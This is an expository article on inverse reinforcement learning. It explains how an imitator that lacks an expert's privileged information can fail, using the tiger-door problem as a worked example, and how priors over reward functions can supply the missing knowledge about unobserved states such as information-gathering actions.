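# Priors over reward functions as a way to pass expert knowledge to an imitator in inverse reinforcement learning

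## Learning a task from an expert who knows more than the imitator

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a robot or program that chooses actions) learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. Engineers use it when demonstrating a task is easier than defining success at it. For example, hardly anyone who can drive across a busy junction could write a formula that scores every way of crossing it.

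Imitation can fail when the expert knows something that the learner, or imitator, does not. A driver who knows that the road is dry takes a bend at normal speed. A self-driving car that copies the driver but cannot sense ice will sometimes take an icy bend at the same speed. It would be safer for the car to slow down early and test the brakes, but the recordings contain no example of that because the driver never needed to do it. One remedy is to give the imitator a prior over reward functions, which is a set of starting beliefs about what is worth doing, and in particular about how much reward it loses by stopping to gather information.

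### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a driver is waiting at a junction. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, such as the position and speed of each car. At every time step the driver picks an *action*, here either "go" or "wait". A *policy* is a rule for picking actions from what the agent has observed; in general it gives a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each state s. The *reward function* gives a number to each state, or to each pair of a state and an action. In this example, it gives 10 for being across the junction, -100 for being in a collision and 0 for everything else. The states, actions and reward function, together with the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, form a *Markov decision process*. Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can find a policy that collects a high total reward in such a process.

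The *discount factor* γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each reward is multiplied by γ once for each step of delay, so the total, called the *return*, is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Vuorio (2024), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Advances in Meta-Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, mentions that γ can be interpreted as reflecting the chance that the agent gets to continue, since a robot, for example, may fall over before it collects any more reward.

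The *Q-value* of an action is the discounted total reward to expect from taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards (the best policy, unless stated otherwise). Set γ to 0.9. If the junction is clear, going now puts the car across one step later, so the Q-value of "go" is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting one step and then going is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and the driver should go. Now let a van approach, so that going at once carries a one-in-ten chance of a collision. The Q-value of "go" drops to 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 - 0.1 × 100) = -0.9. Waiting for the van to pass is still worth 8.1, so the driver should wait. (The reward belongs to the state that the car enters, one step after the action, which is why even an immediate crossing picks up one factor of 0.9. This piece of bookkeeping comes back below.)

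### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*. It fits a policy that makes the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible, given the states in which the expert took them. It takes no account of goals. Its best-known weakness is drift, in which a small mistake takes the imitator to a state that the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow and makes a bigger mistake. Demonstrations that cover more states reduce this problem.

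*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, and the imitator then plans its own behaviour to collect that reward. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes the aim as inferring the objective behind the expert's behaviour instead of replicating the policy. Formally, the expert's policy should earn at least as high an expected return under the inferred reward as any other policy. Many reward functions meet this condition, including one that is zero everywhere, so the demonstrations alone do not determine the reward function.

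*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) illustrates the difference with an example. A person moves an object around an obstacle that the robot learning from the movement cannot see. The robot learns the bend in the path and keeps making it when nothing is in the way. A robot that had inferred the goal of moving the object to its destination without hitting anything would have a reason to leave out the bend whenever it knew the way was clear.

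In Bayesian IRL, the *prior* is the probability that the imitator gives to each possible reward function before it sees any demonstrations. The *posterior* is the updated probability after it sees them. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) showed how to compute the posterior from prior knowledge and the expert's actions.

### The imitation gap

Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, model what the imitator is missing as a *context* θ, a hidden fact about the environment that stays fixed while the agent acts. The expert knows θ, while the imitator knows only the prior probability of each value. The context affects how the environment responds to actions but not the reward function. In the driving example, θ could be the grip of the road surface. The goal of crossing the junction quickly and safely is the same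 in summer and winter, but the brakes work differently. The assumption that the reward function is the same in every context matters because it lets the imitator apply what it infers about the reward from experts in many contexts to the context where it ends up.

The context is one kind of *privileged information*, meaning anything the expert or the designer knows and the imitator cannot observe when it acts. An expert with privileged information can also be a program. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) point out in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* that researchers on robot navigation often use as the expert a shortest-path program that reads the complete map of the building.

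An *imitation gap* exists when the expert's behaviour is not the best behaviour for the imitator, because the imitator observes less. Privileged information creates no gap if the expert would act the same way without it, since the imitator can then copy the expert. According to *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026), copying fails exactly when two states look identical to the imitator but the expert acts differently in them. The imitator has to use the same action probabilities in both states, so it must fail to match the expert in at least one. Unlike drift, this error does not shrink with more data, and the lowest imitation error the imitator can reach is above zero as long as such pairs of states occur with nonzero probability. In the paper's example, an agent has to reach a goal on a grid without touching the obstacles. The expert sees every neighbouring cell and never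 has to turn. The imitator sees only the three cells in front of it, so it has to turn around to look, which the expert never demonstrates.

Weihs and colleagues prove that, for each observation the imitator can make, behavioural cloning returns the expert's action probabilities averaged over all the states that would produce that observation. In their example, the goal lies at the left or right end of a corridor with equal probability. The expert knows which end and walks straight there. The imitator starts in the middle and can see only a short distance. Its best plan would be to choose a direction, walk until the end comes into view, and turn back if the goal is not there. Cloning instead teaches it to step left or right with equal probability at each step until it happens to wander close to an end.

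The averaged policy only wastes time in the corridor, but it loses reward in a second example from the same paper, which has a row of doors. With four doors, the first opens only with a code and always gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give -2. The expert knows which is which and always opens the door that gives 2. An imitator that copies the expert picks among those three doors at random and gets (2 - 2 - 2)/3 on average, or about -0.67. It would get more by opening the first door, but none of the demonstrations show that.

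Trained systems behave as the proof predicts. *IGDrivSim* (2024), a benchmark for self-driving cars, includes a test in a small maze, where an imitator with a limited view learns by behavioural cloning from an expert who sees the whole maze. The imitator never learns to explore as it needs to. When both have the same view, whether full or limited, cloning quickly reaches the highest possible return. The failure therefore comes from the mismatch in what the two can see, not from the difficulty of the maze.

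The problem also occurs in language models. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the expert is a model with a reference answer in its input, and the imitator works without the reference. Starting from partial solutions that had gone wrong, the smaller expert (1.7 billion parameters) recovered a correct answer in 77% of cases and the imitator in 37%. With an empty reference, the expert also recovered in only 37% of cases, so its whole advantage came from the reference, which the imitator never has. By matching such an expert, the imitator can again learn at best the expert's average behavior over references it cannot see.

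An imitation gap does more harm when wrong guesses have worse consequences. Vuorio and colleagues describe a fruit-picking robot that learns from human pickers, who judge ripeness by sight and touch. A picker may reach for a fruit that looks ripe, feel that it is too hard and leave it on the branch. The robot has no sense of touch, so if it picks everything that looks ripe from one side, it will pick a lot of underripe fruit. A better robot would turn a borderline fruit on the branch to inspect all sides before deciding. No human picker demonstrates this because squeezing the fruit is quicker.

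Vuorio also considers a robot that has to cross terrain with steep ledges, where a mistake can do more harm than picking a basket of hard fruit. The expert knows where the ledges are and stays well clear of them. A robot without that knowledge should move slowly and turn around when it detects an edge, but the expert does neither. Where mistakes do little harm, an imitator can learn by trial and error. It guesses the context, acts as an expert in that context would, and revises the guess based on how the environment responds. Among ledges, the first wrong guess may destroy the robot. The robot needs to explore safely before it commits to a guess, and it has to learn to do so from something other than the demonstrations.

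### The tiger and the treasure

The smallest problem with all of these features has two doors. Gold is behind one and a tiger is behind the other, with equal probability for each arrangement. The agent can open either door or listen. *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) used the problem to study decisions under uncertainty. In that version, the agent's reward is 10 for opening the door with the gold, −100 for opening the door with the tiger, and −1 for listening. Listening gives the right answer 85% of the time, and the game restarts after a door is opened.

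Vuorio and colleagues turned the tiger problem into an imitation problem. The rewards stay the same, but the game ends after the agent opens one door. The context θ specifies which door hides the tiger. An agent that listens moves to state T₁ or T₂, depending on which door it hears the tiger behind, and receives a reward of -1. What it hears is correct with probability above one half. An expert knows θ, so it opens the door with the gold without ever listening.

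Across many demonstrations the expert opens door 1 about half the time and door 2 the other half. To an imitator that does not know θ this looks like a coin flip, and a policy that copies it really is one. Count the return from the starting state, which pays nothing. One step later the agent stands in front of the gold or the tiger, with equal probability:

γ × (½ × 10 + ½ × (-100)) = -45γ

Now let the hint be perfect, and let the agent listen once before it opens a door. The first step takes it to T₁ or T₂ and brings -1, discounted once. The second step takes it to the gold and brings 10, discounted twice:

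-γ + 10γ²

Vuorio and colleagues give this second return as 10γ - 1, which is the same expression divided by γ. They seem to have started discounting one step later than they did for the coin flip. Listening has a much higher return with either expression.

With γ at 0.95, the expert earns 9.5, the agent that listens once earns about 8.1 and the agent that flips a coin earns about -42.8. An agent that doesn't know where the tiger is can therefore come within about 1.4 of the expert's return by listening. If it copies the expert instead, it is in effect flipping a coin and earns over 50 less than the expert.

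An imitator could do this arithmetic itself if it knew the reward function, but in the setting of Vuorio and colleagues it does not. It has the demonstrations and a simulator to practise in, and it never observes a reward in either. It can learn a fair amount about gold and tigers from the demonstrations, since experts who know what is behind the doors keep choosing the same thing, but it can learn nothing from them about T₁ and T₂, because no expert ever goes there.

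Suppose that the penalty for listening were 60 instead of 1. The expert would behave exactly as before, so the recordings would be identical. But listening once and then opening the right door would now return about -48, which is worse than the coin flip, so the imitator would be right not to listen. At this discount factor, a perfect hint is worth listening for only if the penalty is below 54.5. The imitator has to know which side of that threshold the real penalty is on before it can decide whether to listen. The expert never listens, so the imitator can't learn this from the recordings and needs another source.

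## What demonstrations leave open about the reward

Infinitely many reward functions fit any set of recordings equally well, and the unknown penalty for listening is one example of this ambiguity. Much of the ambiguity is harmless because the same imitator behavior is best under each of the competing rewards. In an imitation gap, problems arise when different rewards make different behavior best for the imitator.

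### Changes to the reward that leave the best plan alone

The reward function that is zero everywhere is the extreme case, since it makes every policy optimal. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the order of the returns stays the same.

Adding a constant to the reward is safe only if every state gets it, including the terminal state, where the agent stays after the game ends. In the tiger problem with γ = 0.99, adding 2 to every reward except the terminal one raises the reward for gold to 12 and the reward for listening from -1 to 1. An agent that listens forever then collects about 99, while one that opens the right door collects about 12, so even the expert would never stop listening.

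Andrew Ng and colleagues described a less obvious change in 1999, *potential shaping*. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, with 0 for terminal states, and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) - Φ(s)

The bonus for entering a state cancels against the penalty for leaving it one step later. For example, if Φ is 50 in the hint states T₁ and T₂, the agent gains 0.99 × 50 = 49.5 when it enters one and loses 50 when it leaves, which is also 49.5 after one step of discounting. Over a whole trajectory only -Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state, and that is the same for every policy. The terms cancel wherever the tiger is, so an imitator that doesn't know θ would also make the same plan with either version of the reward.

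### How far the expert's policy narrows the reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s under the expert's policy π, and P(s′ | s, a) the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every state s and every action a,

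Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where both sums run over the possible next states s′. In words, the expert's action leads to next states that are on average at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. These conditions are all inequalities. An action that the expert rejects can be slightly worse or a thousand times worse, and the condition holds either way.

Recordings contain even less information than the full policy because they cover only the states the expert visits. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that an optimal expert's trajectories leave the reward almost unconstrained in all other states. The only constraint is that no action leading out of the visited states may be better than what the expert did.

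An expert who makes mistakes reveals more. Many IRL methods assume that the expert picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where the *rationality coefficient* β sets how reliably the expert picks the action with the highest Q-value. How often the expert picks one action rather than another then measures the difference between their Q-values:

log π(a | s) - log π(b | s) = β(Q(s, a) - Q(s, b))

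This is an equation, so it gives the size of the difference as well as its sign. Skalse and colleagues proved that the policy of such an expert determines the reward up to potential shaping and one other change, which shifts reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's average reward the same. This second change causes a problem when the imitator moves to an environment with different transition probabilities, because the average reward it infers for every action whose probabilities differ there could be any number. The problem arises only if the reward can vary with an action's outcome. Vuorio and colleagues let the reward depend only on the current state and action, so they do not face it.

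Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, wrote out the remaining freedom as a formula. Their expert maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, which again makes better actions exponentially more likely. Take such a policy π, and choose any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward function then has π as its optimal policy and v as the value of each state:

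R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) - γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

With n states and k actions, the reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy gives only n(k - 1) independent constraints on them, because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so n numbers stay free. Observing a second expert can reduce this freedom to a single constant. Cao and colleagues proved that this happens when the two experts share a reward function but have different discount factors or transition probabilities, and the difference is rich enough.

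Demonstrations in a single environment can be enough to identify the reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies the same kind of partly random expert in environments where actions have certain outcomes and the task has a time limit. With a single starting state, the expert's behaviour determines the total reward of every possible trajectory up to a constant. To recover the reward of each state and action from these totals, the trajectories have to overlap in enough different ways. When the agent can get from any state and action to any other, the condition is that the lengths of all loops have no common factor above 1 and that the time limit is long enough. A single place where the agent can stay put satisfies the condition on loops, so Kim and colleagues advise neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values in a maze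 to let the mouse stand still.

Work from the past year has refined these results, but the ambiguity remains. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that it arises because the policy depends only on differences between actions. The paper picks one reward by imposing a normalisation, a convention that adds no information about what the expert wants. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, finds a similar limit for agents whose choices are exact Bayesian updates. Their behaviour reveals how much they favour one option over another, but not the absolute level of reward in each situation.

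Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) proved in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that for rewards that are linear in known features, the squared error in the inferred parameters shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. They weight each error by how strongly it affects the fit to the expert. A parameter with no effect on the fit, such as the reward of a state that no recording could reach, therefore adds nothing to this error, however wrong its estimate is.

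The remaining ambiguity about the reward is rarely a problem for ordinary imitation. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data determine the reward well enough to compute an optimal policy for the environment the data came from. That would be enough for an imitator that could see θ. An imitator that can't see θ has a different planning problem, and its best plan can depend on differences between reward functions that the expert's inequalities leave open.

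### The tiger problem by hand

Fixing the reward for gold at 10 and the reward for the terminal state at 0 removes the freedom to rescale and shift the rewards. This leaves two unknowns, the reward h for a hint and the reward t for the tiger.

Ng and Russell's condition turns into two inequalities. From the starting state, the expert can move to the gold, which is worth 10, or to the tiger, which is worth t. It can also listen and then open the right door, and the hint state is worth h + 10γ to it. The expert always goes straight to the gold, so

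t < 10 and h < 10(1 - γ)

The expert loses 10(1 - γ) by getting the gold one step later. If the reward h for a hint were larger than that, the expert would listen. This bound on h is the same however many times the expert considers listening, because each extra step adds another h and delays the gold again. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.1.

So the recordings fit a small reward for listening, a penalty of 1 or a penalty of a million. They also fit any reward for opening the tiger's door that is lower than the reward for finding the gold, whether slightly or vastly lower. The table shows what an imitator should do for six pairs of these values that fit the recordings, when γ is 0.99 and each hint is right 85% of the time. A door's lead is the number of hints in its favour minus the number in favour of the other door.

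| Reward of a hint | Reward of the tiger | Best plan for the imitator | Average number of listens |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | -100 | Listen until one door leads by 3 | 4.2 |
| -1 | -1000 | Listen until one door leads by 4 | 5.7 |
| 0.05 | -100 | Listen until one door leads by 5 | 7.1 |
| -1 | 0 | Listen once | 1 |
| -1 | 9 | Open a door at once | 0 |
| -60 | -100 | Open a door at once | 0 |

The top row uses the true rewards. At a lead of three, the chance of opening the wrong door is about 0.55%, so the expected reward from opening is 10 - 110 × 0.0055, or about 9.4. A lead of four would raise this to 9.9, but reaching it takes about one and a half more listens on average, and each listen reduces the total reward by 1. Every other row follows from the same comparison. An expert who knows θ never makes that comparison, because its chance of opening the wrong door is zero from the start.

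### How maximum-entropy IRL picks a reward anyway

Most IRL programs return a single reward function, so they need a rule for choosing one. The best-known rule comes from *maximum-entropy IRL*, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. It selects behaviour that matches the expert's on average and is otherwise as random as possible. If each action has only one possible outcome, this makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Kim and colleagues point out that researchers often apply the same formula to environments with random outcomes, where it can be wrong. For instance, if actions don't affect what happens next, no agent can make the rewarding trajectories more likely.

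A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles random outcomes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write its objective as a contest between a reward function and a policy:

min over R, max over π: (return of π under R) - (return of the expert under R) + (1/β) × (randomness of π)

The program alternates between two steps. It finds the best partly random policy for the current reward, then raises the reward of states that the expert visits more often than this policy does and lowers the reward of states that the policy visits more often. It stops when the expert and the policy visit each state equally often.

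If the expert never enters a state, the second step can only lower that state's reward. The program cannot distinguish a state the expert avoided because it is terrible from one the expert had no use for. Vuorio and colleagues therefore warn that IRL can penalise all unvisited states equally.

Suppose all rewards in the tiger problem start at zero, the terminal state's reward stays there, and the two hint states share one reward. The model of the expert at first chooses each of the three actions a third of the time, and always opens the correct door after listening. With the update rule that Vuorio and colleagues use, which has the same form, the first step raises the reward for the gold by about 0.33 times the step size and lowers the rewards for the tiger and the hint by the same amount, so listening and meeting the tiger now have the same negative reward.

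The reward for the hint then falls below the reward for the tiger. Listening still leads to gold one step later, so the model keeps giving it a higher probability than opening the wrong door, and the program keeps lowering its reward. If nothing else constrains the rewards, the gaps between them grow for as long as the program runs, because the model always gives listening some probability. The ratios settle, however. With gold rescaled to 10, the tiger's reward approaches about -10 and the hint's about -20. The true values are -100 and -1, so the program ranks them in the wrong order. An imitator that plans with the inferred rewards opens a door at random, and would do so even if the hints were perfect.

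Lowering the reward of states that the expert skips makes sense when the expert and imitator have the same information. The imitator should then probably avoid the states that a well-informed expert avoids, and the rule keeps it close to behaviour that works. In the tiger problem, however, the rule discourages the one action that could save the imitator.

### Whether more demonstrations would help

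More recordings of an expert who always acts optimally and always knows θ would only repeat the two inequalities above. Varying the discount factor doesn't help either, since the bound on the hint, 10(1 - γ), stays above zero even for a very patient expert. No recording of this kind could show that listening has a negative reward. The theorem of Cao and colleagues about two experts doesn't apply here, because it requires experts who take every action some of the time.

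Recording the expert in both contexts helps the imitator rule out some rewards. If the tiger is always behind door 2, a reward for opening door 1 explains the recordings as well as a reward for gold does. Recordings with the tiger behind door 1 rule out the first explanation. But the expert skips the hints in both contexts, so recording both adds no information about h.

Mistakes by the expert could help in principle. With β = 1 and the true rewards, the expert would listen on about a quarter of its first moves, and the imitator could infer the penalty for listening from that frequency. It would learn much less about the tiger, because the Q-values of the two doors differ by 108.9 and the expert would open the wrong one only about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. The imitator would also need to know β, since the frequencies determine only the product of β and each gap in Q-value. If it assumes that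 β is 1 when the expert never errs, it will take the absence of listening as evidence of a large penalty.

An expert who lacks the information is far more useful. Suppose the expert doesn't know where the tiger is, and always opens a door once the hints favor that door by three. If the imitator knows that the tiger's reward is -100, it can conclude that the reward of a hint lies between about -1.7 and -0.24. If it doesn't know this, it learns only which combinations of the two rewards fit, since increasing both penalties can leave the stopping point unchanged. Straub and colleagues, whose work Vuorio and colleagues describe as close to their own, infer such unknowns from agents that act with incomplete information. In the orchard, a picker wearing thick gloves would have to turn borderline fruit on the branch to look at it. If the gloves remove exactly the information the robot lacks, the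 imitation gap disappears and the robot can copy the picker.

Demonstrations in different environments can also work, as long as the unknown reward affects what the expert does in them. According to Cao and colleagues, Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that a well-chosen set of environments determines a reward that depends only on the state, up to scaling and a constant, even if the expert never makes mistakes. For the tiger problem, one could build a room where the only way to the gold leads through a hint state, put a coin next to the entrance, and let the expert take only one of the two. With γ at 0.99, the expert prefers the gold if h + 9.9 exceeds the coin's value. If it takes a coin worth 9 but leaves one worth 8.5, then h lies between -1.4 and -0.9.

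Narrowing down t, the reward for opening the tiger's door, requires a situation in which even the expert risks meeting the tiger. Suppose the expert faces a single door and can either open it or walk away for a reward of 0. If the expert opens the door when the chance of a tiger is 8% but walks away at 10%, then t lies between -115 and -90. The four choices so far have narrowed the ranges of both numbers more than any quantity of ordinary recordings could.

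Someone who already suspects that hints and tigers are what matters can easily design these rooms. It is harder with a robot among ledges, because somebody would have to find a safe way to make the expert choose between a slow inspection and a risky step. Often the demonstrations have already been recorded, and the expert knew θ in all of them. The penalty for a hint then has to come from another source, such as a designer who writes it into the imitator's prior.

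## Choosing a prior over reward functions

*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) defines a prior over reward functions as a measure that gives every set B of reward functions the probability that the true reward function is in B. If the reward depends only on the state and there are N states, a reward function is a list of N numbers, and the prior is a probability density over such lists.

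If the gold's reward in the tiger problem is fixed at 10, only the hint's reward h and the tiger's reward t are unknown, so the prior is a density over a plane. At γ = 0.99, recordings of a perfect expert rule out every point with h above 0.1 or t above 10 but don't change the relative probabilities of the other points. Anything else the imitator believes about the penalty for listening comes from the prior.

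### Four standard priors

Ramachandran and Amir start by treating the rewards of different states as independent draws from one distribution. They justify this by the principle of maximum entropy, which recommends the least structured distribution when nothing else is known. They then suggest four distributions for the reward r of a single state:

- Uniform: p(r) = 1 / (2R_max), for r between -R_max and R_max
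- Gaussian: p(r) = exp(-r² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))
- Laplace: p(r) = exp(-|r| / b) / (2b)
- Beta: p(r) = 1 / (π√(r(R_max - r))), for r between 0 and R_max

(The constants in the last two differ from those in the paper, whose versions don't add up to a total probability of 1.)

The uniform prior suits a designer who has no opinion about the rewards beyond their maximum size. The Gaussian and Laplace priors suit environments where most states have almost no reward. If both have the same variance, a reward more than four standard deviations from zero is about 55 times as probable under the Laplace prior as under the Gaussian, so the Laplace prior is a better fit when a few states are very important. The Beta prior has peaks at both ends of its range. Ramachandran and Amir propose it for planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones. However, their formula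 is symmetric, so it makes high rewards as common as low ones. A designer who expects few goals would need an asymmetric version that makes high rewards less probable than low ones.

The table applies these priors to h and t, with γ at 0.99 and perfect hints. The averages exclude h above 0.1 and t above 10, which the recordings have ruled out. An imitator that never observes rewards and wants the highest expected return can plan with these averages, because a return is a sum of rewards. It should listen if the average of h is greater than half the average of t minus 4.9.

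| Prior on h and on t | Average h | Average t | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from -100 to 100 | -50 | -45 | Open a door at random |
| Gaussian, mean 0, σ = 10 | -7.9 | -2.9 | Open a door at random |
| Gaussian, mean 0, σ = 1 | -0.7 | 0 | Listen once |
| Laplace, b = 10 | -9.9 | -4.5 | Open a door at random |
| Beta from 0 to 10 | 0.03 | 5 | Listen once |

With the true rewards, -1 and -100, the imitator should listen. Two of the priors lead to that plan, but not because they encode any knowledge about listening. Under the Beta prior, the tiger has a positive reward, half that of the gold. Under the Gaussian priors, the decision depends only on σ and changes at a σ of about 7.

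The effect of a uniform prior depends on the scale on which it is uniform. If penalties between 0 and 100 are equally likely, the imitator acts as if the penalty for a hint were 50, and only 1% of the probability is on penalties below 1. A designer who thinks in orders of magnitude might express the same lack of opinion by making the logarithm of the penalty uniform over penalties from 0.01 to 100, which puts half of the probability below 1.

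### The mean and the width

A designer who has an opinion about the reward function can express it through the prior's mean, and their confidence in it through the prior's variance. Vuorio and colleagues use a Gaussian prior with mean ω₀ and variance σ₀². The variance controls how far the demonstrations can move the imitator from ω₀. As σ₀² approaches zero, the demonstrations stop having any effect.

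Suppose the designer's best guess for h is -1, the true value. The IRL program is given the other rewards but uses an incorrect rationality coefficient β of 1, so 100 recordings without any listening shift its estimate of h toward a larger penalty. The most probable value of h after the recordings is -1.2 if σ₀ is 0.1, -3.6 if σ₀ is 1 and -7.3 if σ₀ is 10.

For states that the expert visits often, a wide prior does little harm because the recordings soon outweigh it. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) describes how a narrower prior helps by preventing a few data points from pulling the estimate far from the truth. For the hint state, the recordings pull the estimate in the wrong direction, and a narrow prior keeps it close to the designer's guess.

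### Priors that connect the states

If the prior treats rewards in different states as independent, the imitator learns nothing about one state's reward from another's. A prior that relates them lets the imitator use evidence from visited states to infer rewards in unvisited ones.

Ramachandran and Amir tried this in simulated adventure games, where an agent looks for treasure in a dungeon and avoids guards and traps. A state consists of the agent's position and a set of yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has the key. Neighbouring states often have similar rewards (once the agent has the treasure, it hardly matters whether the door is locked). To express this, they borrowed the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets:

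P(R) = (1/Z) exp(-J Σ R(s)R(s′) - H Σ R(s))

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states and the second over all states, while Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When J is negative, neighbouring states are likely to have rewards of the same sign. Estimates based on this prior were closer to the true rewards than those based on a uniform or Gaussian prior.

A more common way to connect states is to describe them by features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features:

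R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + …

The prior is then a distribution over the weights. For the robot among the ledges, a slow inspection might have no drawback except the time and battery charge it uses. If the recordings show how the expert trades these against progress, the imitator can infer the reward for an inspection even though no expert ever made one. This only works if the unvisited state has no important feature of its own. In the tiger experiment of Vuorio and colleagues, every state has its own feature, so the rewards of other states contain no information about the hint's reward.

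Gaussian processes connect the rewards of different states without a weighted sum. The designer chooses a kernel, a function that sets how strongly the rewards of two states are correlated, usually so that the correlation falls with the distance d between their features. A common kernel is exp(-d²/2ℓ²). With this kernel and a prior mean of zero, an imitator that knows only one state's reward, and knows it exactly, estimates the reward of a state at distance ℓ to be 61% of that value. The estimate falls to 14% at 2ℓ and 1% at 3ℓ, so the imitator's estimates for states far from the recordings are close to the prior mean. The choice of ℓ is therefore a guess about unvisited states. Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, list the difficulty of choosing a kernel among the approach's basic limitations.

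Some priors also fix the scale of the rewards, which the expert's behaviour does not determine. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, use a Dirichlet prior, under which the rewards are never negative and add up to 1. Fixing the scale separates the size of the rewards from the expert's reliability, which cannot be done from the expert's choices alone. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, require the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1. They want to bound how much worse the imitator does than the best possible policy, and without a fixed scale that shortfall could be any size. A designer who wants to attach a penalty to a hint also needs a scale, because a penalty of 1 means little unless the reward for the gold is known.

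### The prior inside ordinary IRL

Most IRL programs return one reward function and never mention a prior. Many of them have one anyway. To see why, take the *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) estimate, which is the single most probable reward function after the demonstrations. It is the reward function R that maximises

log P(demonstrations | R) + log P(R)

The first term measures how well R fits the expert. The second comes from the prior. It penalizes the squares of the rewards if the prior is Gaussian and their absolute values if it is Laplace, and it is constant if the prior is uniform. A program that maximizes fit minus a penalty on large rewards is therefore computing a MAP estimate, whether or not its designers intended it to.

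In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2011) identified, for each of five well-known algorithms, the prior that makes the MAP estimate equal to the algorithm's answer. They assumed that the probability of the demonstrations is proportional to exp(βf), where f is the algorithm's measure of fit.

| Algorithm | Measure of fit | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's IRL from recordings | How close the expert's return is to the best possible return | Uniform |
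| Maximum-margin planning, without its loss term | The same gap, or its square | Gaussian |
| MWAL, which treats imitation as a game | The smallest lead over the expert on any feature | Uniform |
| Policy matching | Squared differences from the expert's action frequencies | Uniform |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Log-probability of the recordings | Uniform |

Ng and Russell gave an algorithm for the case where the expert's whole policy is known and optimal. Ramachandran and Amir proved that it returns the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior. The prior is Laplace because the algorithm subtracts a multiple of the rewards' absolute values from its objective.

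These results mean that maximum-entropy IRL treats all rewards as equally likely, even if its user doesn't believe they are. In the tiger problem, a uniform prior does nothing to stop the program from lowering the hint's reward. The choice of how to measure fit is also a hidden assumption. Four of the five algorithms share a uniform prior but give different results because they measure fit differently.

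Choi and Kim also tested how much the prior matters. They divided a 24 × 24 grid into regions, drew each region's weight from a Gaussian distribution, and gave the program 10 recordings of 50 steps each. With 144 regions, replacing a uniform prior with the correct Gaussian one reduced the error in the inferred weights from 8.46 to 1.30. The resulting policy's shortfall in return fell much less, from 0.57 to 0.45. With 36 regions, the error in the weights fell by a factor of five, but the shortfall rose slightly, from 0.13 to 0.16.

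In those grids the imitator sees everything the expert sees. When the expert sees more, as in an imitation gap, errors in the weights can do far more damage, so a result like this one doesn't justify choosing a prior carelessly.

### Writing the prior down

The simplest source for a prior is a person who knows the task. According to Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, Bayesian reinforcement learning in general assumes that the designer can express prior information as a probability distribution, and one of its main challenges is finding the right representation for that information.

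Choi and Kim give an example with a simulated racing car. The reward has five weights, for reaching the goal, leaving the track, and being on the track at zero, low or high speed. They assumed the designer knows the driver wants to reach the goal, but not how the driver feels about speed or leaving the track. So they gave the goal's weight a Gaussian prior with mean 1 and the other weights Gaussian priors with mean 0, all with variance 1. The MAP estimate from five recorded drives by an expert who likes speed produced a car that reached the goal in about 25 steps on average, compared with 20 for the expert.

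The expert was indifferent to leaving the track, but the program inferred a penalty of 0.19 for it. The expert spent fewer than two of its 20 steps off the track, and programs of this kind often infer a penalty for something the expert rarely does, even if the expert is indifferent to it. The prior mean of 0 was correct for this weight, but the prior was too wide to keep the estimate near 0.

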